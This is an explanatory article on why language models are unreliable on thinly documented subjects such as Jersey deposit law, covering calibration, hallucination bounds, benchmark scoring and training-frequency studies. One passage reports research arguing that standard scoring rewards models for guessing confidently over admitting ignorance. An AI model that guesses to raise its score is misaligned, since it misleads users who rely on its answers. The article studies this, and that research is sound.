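# How reliable AI models are on thinly documented specialist subjects

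## What thinly documented subjects are and how reliability is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until its predictions improve. The model answers most questions about law, medicine, engineering and other fields in the same fluent prose, but the documents cover those fields very unevenly. They include a great deal about English contract law or diabetes, and very little about the tenancy law of a small island or a disease with forty known patients. A thin-data subdomain is a part of a specialist field, like these last two, about which developers had little text to train on. A model's average score is a poor guide to how often it is right in such subdomains, or to whether it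 detects that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

### A deposit in Jersey

Suppose a tenant in Jersey, a self-governing island of about 100,000 people in the English Channel, asks a model what can happen to a landlord who never put the deposit into the official scheme. Under Regulation 28 of the *Residential Tenancy (Deposit Scheme) (Jersey) Regulations 2014*, the landlord must pay the money to the scheme's administrator within 30 days of receiving it. A landlord who fails to do so commits an offence, with a fine of "level 3 on the standard scale". The amount is in another statute, the *Criminal Justice (Standard Scale of Fines) (Jersey) Law 1993*, which now sets level 3 at £10,000.

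To answer from memory, a model must have learned that Jersey has its own scheme, that the penalty is a criminal fine, and what level 3 means on the island. Each of these has a better-known counterpart in England or Britain. In England a court may order the landlord to pay the tenant up to three times the deposit, according to the British government's page *Tenancy deposit protection*, but the Jersey Regulations contain no such award. Level 3 on the British standard scale is £1,000 in the *Criminal Justice Act 1982*, a tenth of the Jersey sum. The Jersey scheme and one of the English schemes are both called mydeposits.

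Outdated text from Jersey itself can also mislead a model. When deposit protection became compulsory, the Government of Jersey (2015) announced a fine of up to £2,000. The current scale dates from an amendment in force since September 2016, but the local news site Bailiwick Express (2021) was still giving the £2,000 figure. In April 2026 the island amended its main tenancy law and set up a Rent Tribunal. A model that has picked up this news might well send the tenant to the tribunal, which cannot deal with deposits (Government of Jersey, *Tenant and landlord rights*).

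### Training text and the long tail

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. The usual alternative is retrieval augmentation, in which software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Many products now do this, but tests of parametric knowledge still matter, partly because a model with incomplete knowledge of a subject may not search, or may search for the wrong thing.

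Models learn facts better when they recur in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by three Google researchers, describes the mechanism. Each passage of training text adjusts the model's weights slightly, and the expected adjustment towards a given fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Common facts are therefore reinforced steadily, while rare ones get a few erratic adjustments that later training on other matters can overwrite. The model can also often lower its training error on a rare fact by predicting something generic, such as "peasant" for the occupation of a person born in eighteenth-century France. The English answer to the Jersey question would be a similar error. A model may fail to encode a fact (the weights never store it) or fail to recall it (the weights store it, but the model does not produce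 it when asked), and the two failures need different remedies.

In web text, a small number of facts appear very often, and a vast number, known as the long tail, appear only a few times each. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on question answering, gives a typical formal definition, in which a question is long-tail if its subject appears in the text no more than a set number of times. This definition is easy to apply but rather crude. For example, "Jersey" and "deposit" are both common words, but text that joins them correctly is scarce. Badhe and colleagues therefore treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail.

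### How a subject comes to be thin

Badhe and colleagues sort the long tail into linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal kinds. Knowing why text on a subject is missing is more useful than these categories when deciding whether to trust an answer.

Some subjects are thinly documented because few documents exist. A small jurisdiction decides few cases, and fewer people write about them. The procedural habits of a lower court may never be written down. For other subjects, the documents exist but developers may not have had them. Publishers sell many technical standards by the copy, so engineers can work daily from a text that never appears on the open web. Archives that digitised their records late or incompletely leave a similar gap, and the survey finds that models do worse on the history of the places they cover.

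Language is another cause. A low-resource language, human or programming, has little digital text available for training. The software that splits text into pieces for the model makes the problem worse, because it usually suits English and breaks words in other languages into many fragments, which are harder to learn from. Amharic and Sepedi are among the survey's examples. Even a well-documented rule may therefore be thinly documented for a model if the documents are in a low-resource language.

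A subject can also be thinly documented relative to a similar one. Jersey's deposit rules are online, free and in English, but far more has been written about a larger neighbour's similar rules. *RPDR* cites earlier evidence that models confuse rarely mentioned facts with more popular ones, and near-identical legal wording makes that mistake more likely.

Finally, the rules may have changed. There may then be plenty of text, but most of it is out of date. logement.public.lu's *Lease reviews* (2024) explains that Luxembourg cut the maximum rental deposit from three months' rent to two, which made every older page about the limit wrong. Old and new rules can also apply at the same time. Under the Government of Jersey's *Guidance for the Residential Tenancy Law* (2026), a fixed-term lease signed before 15 April 2026 stays under the old law until the term ends, while a tenancy with no end date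 moved to the new law that day. Two tenants could therefore need different answers to the same question about notice.

These causes overlap but have different remedies. For example, a search engine can find last month's amendment but not a judgment that nobody has scanned.

How common something is in the world is different from how much people have written about it. Progeria, a disease of premature ageing, affects only a few hundred children worldwide at any time, but documentaries and newspaper profiles have covered it for decades. The Jersey deposit rule covers every new tenancy on the island that involves a deposit, but hardly anyone has written about it. Prevalence and population can therefore overstate or understate how much a model is likely to have read about a subject.

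### Accuracy, hallucination and abstention

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis, although studies differ on what counts. "Hallucination rate" has two quite different meanings, and comparing figures that use different ones can be misleading.

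Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 hard factual questions in 42 specialist topics, instructed models to answer only when confident. A grading model then marked each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Their measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second formula leaves out the correct answers. It measures the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than answering partially or admitting that it didn't know. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate covers only the 61% of questions that the model didn't get right. It gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49 of every 100 questions asked.

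Other studies count hallucinations as a share of all responses, including abstentions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference description in 38.80% of responses. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of all responses and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. As a share of only the responses that didn't match the reference, the hallucination rates are about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

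Neither version is much use without the accuracy beside it. On the current leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, because this tiny model almost never gives a wrong answer to a question it cannot get right. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%. The test combines both concerns in an index that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and scales the result to run from −100 to 100. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. The best score has risen in a year from 4.8, in November 2025, to 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

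To abstain well, a model has to locate its knowledge boundary, which separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a model can misplace this boundary in either direction, by guessing when it should search or decline to answer, or by looking up what it could already answer reliably.

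### Calibration, and how an average can hide its failure

Confidence, unlike abstention, comes in degrees, and calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, write the condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, where f(X) is the confidence in an answer, Y is 1 if the answer is right, and p is any confidence level the model uses. The confidence may be a figure the model states when asked, a number derived from the probabilities of its words, or a measure of how much its answers agree when someone repeats the question. These measures can differ, so a calibration result applies to a specific combination of model and method.

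The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of nine points. The models were most overconfident on difficult tests and were underconfident on easy ones. One explanation, borrowed from research on people, is that difficulty lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. If models find questions on thinly documented subjects hard, we would expect them to be overconfident there too, but this study varied the difficulty of questions and did not vary the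 rarity of their subjects.

Now take an invented case. A model answers 900 common questions and 100 rare ones, and attaches 90% confidence to every answer.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 855 | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Rare | 100 | 45 | 45% | 90% | +45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the expected calibration error is zero. The model is slightly underconfident on many questions and very overconfident on a few, and these errors cancel out. For someone who asks only rare questions, the model's confidence is still 90%, but more than half of its answers are wrong. Setting a stricter confidence threshold or rescaling the scores doesn't help, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence score.

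Detommaso and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated overall yet underconfident about state capitals and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many overlapping groups of questions as well as overall.

Real models show the pattern to varying degrees. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small model now well out of date, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Its confidence tracked its accuracy closely overall, less closely for little-known people, and very badly for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for areas where confidence tracks accuracy poorly, without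 specifying them in advance. They often found such areas across twelve models and four benchmarks, though these were not necessarily rare subjects, and some combinations of model and benchmark showed a mostly uniform bias instead.

Two further studies link the problem more directly to rarity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether products that models recommended were really in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, the share of a Mistral model's recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% when the users' target items were less popular, but the model's average confidence hardly changed. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error rose from 0.42 on less-rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. An error of 0.42 is already very poor, so an average across both groups would also have shown that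 the model was badly calibrated.

Similar gaps appear between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3's average calibration error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. But Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English, so scarce text cannot be the whole explanation.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study reliability on thinly documented subjects in several ways. Theorists derive limits on accuracy from quantities such as the singleton rate, the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of observations in the training data, but their proofs concern simplified models. When training data is public, experimenters can count how often a fact occurs and compare the count with the model's answers, but they can rarely do this for the models most people use. Tests in law, medicine or engineering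 can include those models and measure how often they fail, but not whether missing training text was the reason. Other tests measure whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Studies of a model's internal workings may explain these results, though they generally require access to its weights.

Trials of remedies such as search or extra training can show that the remedy helped on the questions tested. Records of real use capture harm that no test covered, but they miss errors that nobody noticed and seldom include a count of correct answers. Studies of users are the only direct evidence on whether people believe what they read, but the participants usually have less at stake than people with a real problem, such as a tenant with a month's rent missing.

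Developers mostly do not disclose their training data, which weakens nearly all of this work. Researchers instead use a rarity proxy, a measurable substitute for how often a fact appeared in that data. Chen and colleagues counted links from other Wikipedia pages, the recommender study used product popularity, and medical studies often use disease prevalence, which has the problem that progeria illustrates. Badhe and colleagues regard the lack of a stable working definition of long-tail knowledge as a primary obstacle to progress, and note that a fact rare on the web may be basic knowledge within its profession. Low proxy values can also go with harder questions or less reliable answer keys, so when accuracy falls with the proxy, missing training text is a likely cause but seldom the only possible one.

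## Statistical theory of why rare facts lead to errors

A language model can make things up even if its training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a version of this for pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. Their result ties the rate of false statements to the singleton rate, which depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. The proof concerns a simplified world, so its usefulness for a thinly documented subject depends on how closely the subject resembles that world.

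### Arbitrary facts and unseen facts

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A systematic fact follows from a rule, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can judge that 572 < 120,523 without having seen the pair before. Their example of an arbitrary fact, which doesn't follow from a rule, is who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. If the training text doesn't mention the lunch, the model can't infer what was eaten from the rest of the text. The date of a small court's judgment is similar, and so, more or less, is the size of a fine that a legislature picked from a range of reasonable figures.

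In the simplified world, each document states at most one arbitrary fact, every stated fact is true, and the training documents are independent draws from a single unchanging source. Some facts come up more often than others, and after n draws some have not come up at all. The missing mass is the probability that the next document would state one of these unseen facts. Nobody can observe it directly, but the singleton rate approximates it. This approximation is called the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

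To see why this works, we can remove one of the n observations at random and look for its fact among the rest. The fact will be missing only if it was a singleton, meaning it was seen just once, so the chance of this is the singleton rate. Because the removed observation was an ordinary draw from the source, the singleton rate also estimates the chance that a new draw will produce a fact not yet seen.

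Suppose the training text contains 1,000 observations about a small court's rulings, and 400 of them report something that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.4, so about 40% of further text about the court would report something the model had never seen. For a well-documented court with 20 singletons in 1,000 observations, the rate is 0.02. The samples are the same size, but the second has fewer singletons because writers discuss the same rulings repeatedly.

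### The lower bound

A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if, for each probability z, the statements it generates with probability z also have an average probability of z in the source. This differs from calibration as the match between confidence and accuracy. A model calibrated in their sense has to give unseen statements, as a group, roughly the probability that they have in the source. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so if false statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

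The exact result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's generated statements that are false. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the source's, after averaging within groups of statements to which the model assigns similar probabilities. The number s measures how sparse true statements are, with at most e^(−s) true statements for every false one. The last term allows for sampling error in the singleton rate.

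For 1,000 observations and 99% certainty (δ = 0.01), the last term is about 0.196. The small court's bound therefore falls from 0.4 to about 0.2, before we subtract the other two terms. The well-documented court's bound falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Even without the other two terms, a singleton rate of 0.02 would give a positive bound only with more than about 96,000 observations.

At the same level of certainty, the third term is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. It is negligible for case citations, which have a great many plausible false versions. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 0.82, which is enough to cancel most singleton rates. The bound is useless for the bare question of whether a court allowed or dismissed an appeal, because there is only one wrong answer.

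Kalai and Vempala also proved that nobody can raise the bound much in general. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and spreads the remaining probability evenly over everything else, which makes it hallucinate no more often than the singleton rate. In principle, a calibrated model could keep its errors about the well-documented court to around 2%. Their theory gives no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once. They point out that most references to books and articles appear more than once, yet models have notoriously invented references.

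### Applying the bound to one court

The bound describes a whole body of text, so applying it to a subdomain requires further assumptions. Kalai and Vempala extend it to several types of fact, but they still calculate each type's singleton rate by dividing by the total number of documents. The small court's 400 singletons in a collection of a billion documents give a rate of 0.0000004, which makes the bound negligible.

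To use the figure of 0.4, we have to treat text about the court as a source of its own and make all the assumptions again at that scale:

- The observations are independent draws from one unchanging stream of writing about the court.
- The model is calibrated on statements about this court, which calibration over all text doesn't ensure.
- False statements about the court far outnumber true ones.
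- All unseen statements about it are equally likely to be true.

Real court rulings don't fit most of these assumptions well. Legal databases copy judgments from each other, and if a second website reproduced all 400 singletons, the singleton rate would drop to zero even though nobody had written anything new. Developers who remove duplicates would raise it again. Courts also follow precedent, so some unseen rulings are much more likely than others. Kalai and Vempala partly account for this by letting an unseen statement be up to r times as likely as average and multiplying the third term by r. Their model also generates text without a prompt, whereas a user asks about a particular ruling, often an obscure one.

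### Giving up calibration

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so it allows a badly calibrated model to hallucinate less. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that such a model can do so only by staying closer to its training data. They measured how much probability a model gives to statements outside that data and proved that, under the same assumptions about sparse and patternless facts, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated.

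Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which partly explains why the hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate. They then trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made one of these models, T5-Small, overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%.

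That figure is for biographies the model wrote freely. When Miao and Kearns prompted it for a particular person's details, its error rate hardly changed. The extra training had mainly shifted what the model wrote about, which is little help to someone who needs to know about one obscure ruling. Timing also mattered, since late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

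### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, brought prompts and "I don't know" into the theory by comparing generation with an easier task. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the source and half are false statements picked at random, and the task is to label each as valid or not. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| possible false statements, we label an item valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues proved that

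error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

where |V| is the number of valid statements, and miscalibration now means only the difference between the model and the source in the total probability of statements above the threshold.

A model can misclassify a statement in two ways, and both lead to errors in generation. If it puts a false statement above the threshold, it will generate that statement with at least the threshold probability. It can also put a true statement below the threshold, giving it too little probability. Calibration fixes the total probability below the threshold, and true statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must belong to false ones. For an arbitrary fact that the model has never seen, labelling is no better than tossing a coin, so the misclassification rate is about one half. The generation error rate is about twice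 that, or nearly 1.

Applied to arbitrary facts, this gives a new version of the singleton bound. A singleton is now a question that the training data answers exactly once, and with 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The allowance for birthdays shrinks from 0.82 to 0.005. The sampling term, however, is now much larger. At 1,000 examples it is about 2.4, which wipes out any possible rate, and it takes about 65,000 examples to bring it below the small court's 0.4. The scarcer the text, the less either theorem can guarantee, even though 0.4 remains the best estimate of the missing mass.

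### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to make them admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

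Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and to penalise errors accordingly. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −t/(1 − t), and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for 0.75. A model that is 30% sure of a Jersey penalty has an expected score of 0.3 points under ordinary marking and −1.8 under the 0.75 rule. The AA-Omniscience index, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

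*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tested the argument on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The researchers had each model answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This technique reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, including any penalty for wrong answers, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty, though its form was slightly different when the penalty was zero. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

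The incentive to guess is strongest for rare facts, because guessing can't raise a model's score on questions it already answers correctly. But the argument only shows what a model trained to maximise its score would do. This experiment doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scoring.

### Between arbitrary and systematic

The law of a small jurisdiction is more predictable than what people eat for lunch, but less regular than arithmetic. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extended the theory to such cases, although their subject was scientific discovery. They noticed that if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and almost all are false, as Kalai and Vempala assumed, a model can find a new truth only by extraordinary luck. So they added a middle band, the frontier,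 for unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. Each has a probability between α and β of being true.

When a model generates statements from this band, the expected ratio of true to false ones lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every statement in the band has an even chance of being true, the model produces, on average, one false statement for each true one. The same reasoning suggests how often a model will be right when it fills gaps in Jersey law by analogy. If Jersey follows a neighbour's rule 70% of the time on some topic, and the model has nothing else to go on, it will give about seven right answers for every three wrong ones.

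Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, varying the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once (the singleton rate). The higher this rate, the more often the models recovered materials that entered a public database after the training snapshot. In tests on held-out materials from the original snapshot, hallucinations rose along with discoveries. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data several times, which worsened calibration. A high singleton rate can therefore be useful as well as harmful, because it can mean that a model has seen varied examples from which to generalise. But the total number of examples stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when there is little text overall. The researchers also concede that α and β are difficult to estimate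 in practice.

### Limits on storage

The singleton bound does not explain errors on facts that a model has seen three or ten times. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. A model's parameters (its weights) can store only a limited amount of information, which several groups have measured by training models on artificial data with known information content.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter for facts such as a country's capital. It estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data to rule out generalisation and put the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about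 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels. The figure evidently depends on the model and the data it is asked to store.

Any one thinly documented subject would fit easily within these limits. A thousand rulings at 200 bits each, for example, would need 100,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, a seventy-thousandth of a 7-billion-parameter model. But a model would also have to store every other obscure subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Since pretraining reinforces common facts more, we would expect a model that runs short of space to lose the rare ones first. The capacity figures don't show this, because they measure only how much a model can store.

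*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) makes the more sweeping claim that finite capacity makes hallucination inevitable. Its counting argument establishes that, for any given model, some sets of arbitrary facts are too large to store. But the argument gives no error rate for a particular subject, and it doesn't account for a model declining to answer.

### Abstention and the neighbour's rule

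A model can escape the singleton bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because it abstains far more often than its source does. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The bound applies to pretrained models that keep answering, but nearly everyone uses models with further training, and often with search. For those products, the singleton rate indicates where knowledge is likely to be missing, but the error rate also depends on how well the model detects the gap and how it then responds.

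The theory also helps little with confusion between similar bodies of law. Suppose the question about the Jersey deposit penalty has one correct answer and 1,000 possible wrong ones, and a model gives the English rule a probability of 90% and the Jersey rule 10%. Both are far above the threshold of 1/1,000, so the model labels the Jersey rule correctly, along with 999 of the 1,000 wrong answers, and its miscalibration at that threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues' general inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.0005 − 0.001, which is zero, although the model is wrong nine times out of ten. A lower bound of zero is consistent with this but uninformative. The labelling test picks its false statements at random, so it gives hardly any weight to the one the model is most likely to produce, which comes from the law of a much larger neighbour.

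## Experiments on how often a fact appears in training text

The singleton bound covers facts that appear once or never in the training text, but a thinly documented subject also contains facts that appear five or fifty times. In late 2022, two groups measured how accuracy changes as facts become more common, and much of the later work on rarity builds on their results.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, worked mainly with models whose training text is public. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to a database entry, so "Alighieri" also counted as Dante. Running it on 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks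 on a machine with 128 processor cores.

The researchers then compared these counts with the models' answers to two large sets of general-knowledge questions. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the training text contained about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. That is an average gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

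The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained something useful. They discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant the linker had made a mistake. This was reasonable for general-knowledge questions, but it could have removed the facts most like those in a thinly documented subject.

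Accuracy might also have fallen because questions about obscure things are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers, which were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the people answering could read a supporting passage, so the check shows only that the questions weren't confusing.

The researchers got better evidence by training two models. They trained the first, which had 4.8 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. They then picked 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained the second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall.

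This causal part of the study concerns well-documented facts. On questions with few relevant documents, the two models scored about the same, because the first model already did poorly on them. The experiment shows that a model does badly on a common fact when its training text lacks the relevant documents, but not how much a few extra documents would help with a rare fact.

More web text of the same kind might not supply the missing documents about rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections that different teams had gathered in different ways. They counted the documents relevant to each fact and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections, so a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others.

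### Popularity and model size

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly views of the Wikipedia page about a question's subject as a proxy for rarity, which also works for models whose training data is secret. They drew facts at random from Wikidata and put them into question templates for 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, to make PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that includes many obscure subjects.

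Mallen and colleagues found that on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters was right 15% of the time, one with 20 billion parameters was right 16% of the time, and the much larger GPT-3 was right 19% of the time. Nearly all of the larger models' gains were on popular subjects. The researchers did not retrain any models, so their evidence is only correlational.

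The link between popularity and accuracy also depended on the type of relation. It was weak for questions about which country something is in. Models answered those accurately even for obscure subjects, probably because they can often guess the answer from clues such as the name. Similarly, a model that applies English rules to a small jurisdiction would be right whenever the two places have the same rule, so its score would overstate what it knows about the small jurisdiction.

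Both groups doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that good accuracy on rare facts would take about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model. The later *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives more reason for optimism, reporting that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size across three orders of magnitude.

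Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. Software then checked every reference against bibliographic databases. For 16 models of known size, the results roughly followed the formula

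quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here quality is the average accuracy of the references on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the steep middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in three of the four model families, and ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08 across families.

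A larger model can therefore make up for some scarcity of text, although near the bottom of the curve neither model size nor the amount of text helps much. The test was also fairly lenient because the models were free to cite the best-known work on each topic, which they can't do when a user asks about one particular ruling.

### Separating encoding from recall

None of these studies shows whether a model answers wrongly because it never encoded the fact or because it encoded the fact but could not recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the two causes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, used a model to write ten questions about each, and collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models.

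To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text that comes just before the answer, usually about 100 words, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a direct question. The model tried each version eight times, and they counted the fact as encoded if more than half of its gradable answers to either version were correct.

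Calderon and colleagues tested recall by asking four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two followed the order of the source, like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two reversed it, like "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model had to answer each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. They call this direct recall if the model does it without reasoning first.

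GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models tested, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about 30% directly. The researchers then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these figures gives approximate shares of all the facts in each group:

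| Facts | Not encoded | Encoded but not directly recalled | Directly recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.5% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| Rare | 5.5% | 34.7% | 59.8% |

Recall failures on the rare facts outnumbered encoding failures by about six to one. The scoring rules partly explain this, since a model had to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for recall. The introductory text may also have helped the model guess some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. But the same rules applied to popular facts, so they can't easily explain why recall fell so much more than encoding for rare facts.

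Smaller models encoded fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%. Missing knowledge is still a large part of the problem for people who run small models on their own computers.

GPT-5 also recalled more of the encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). Reversed questions were no harder when the answers were multiple-choice, so the model evidently had some record of the connection. This could matter in law, because legislation usually starts with a rule, and a tenant with a problem wants to know which rule applies.

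### What reasoning recovers

Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer. Although the facts in this test don't require any working out, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, to about 83% and 96%. Calderon and colleagues emphasise that this narrowed the gap between the two groups. But reasoning corrected only about 55% of the recall failures on rare facts, compared with 73% on popular ones.

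Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled. For facts they had not encoded, the figure was at most 20%, and some of those successes were probably inferences or lucky guesses.

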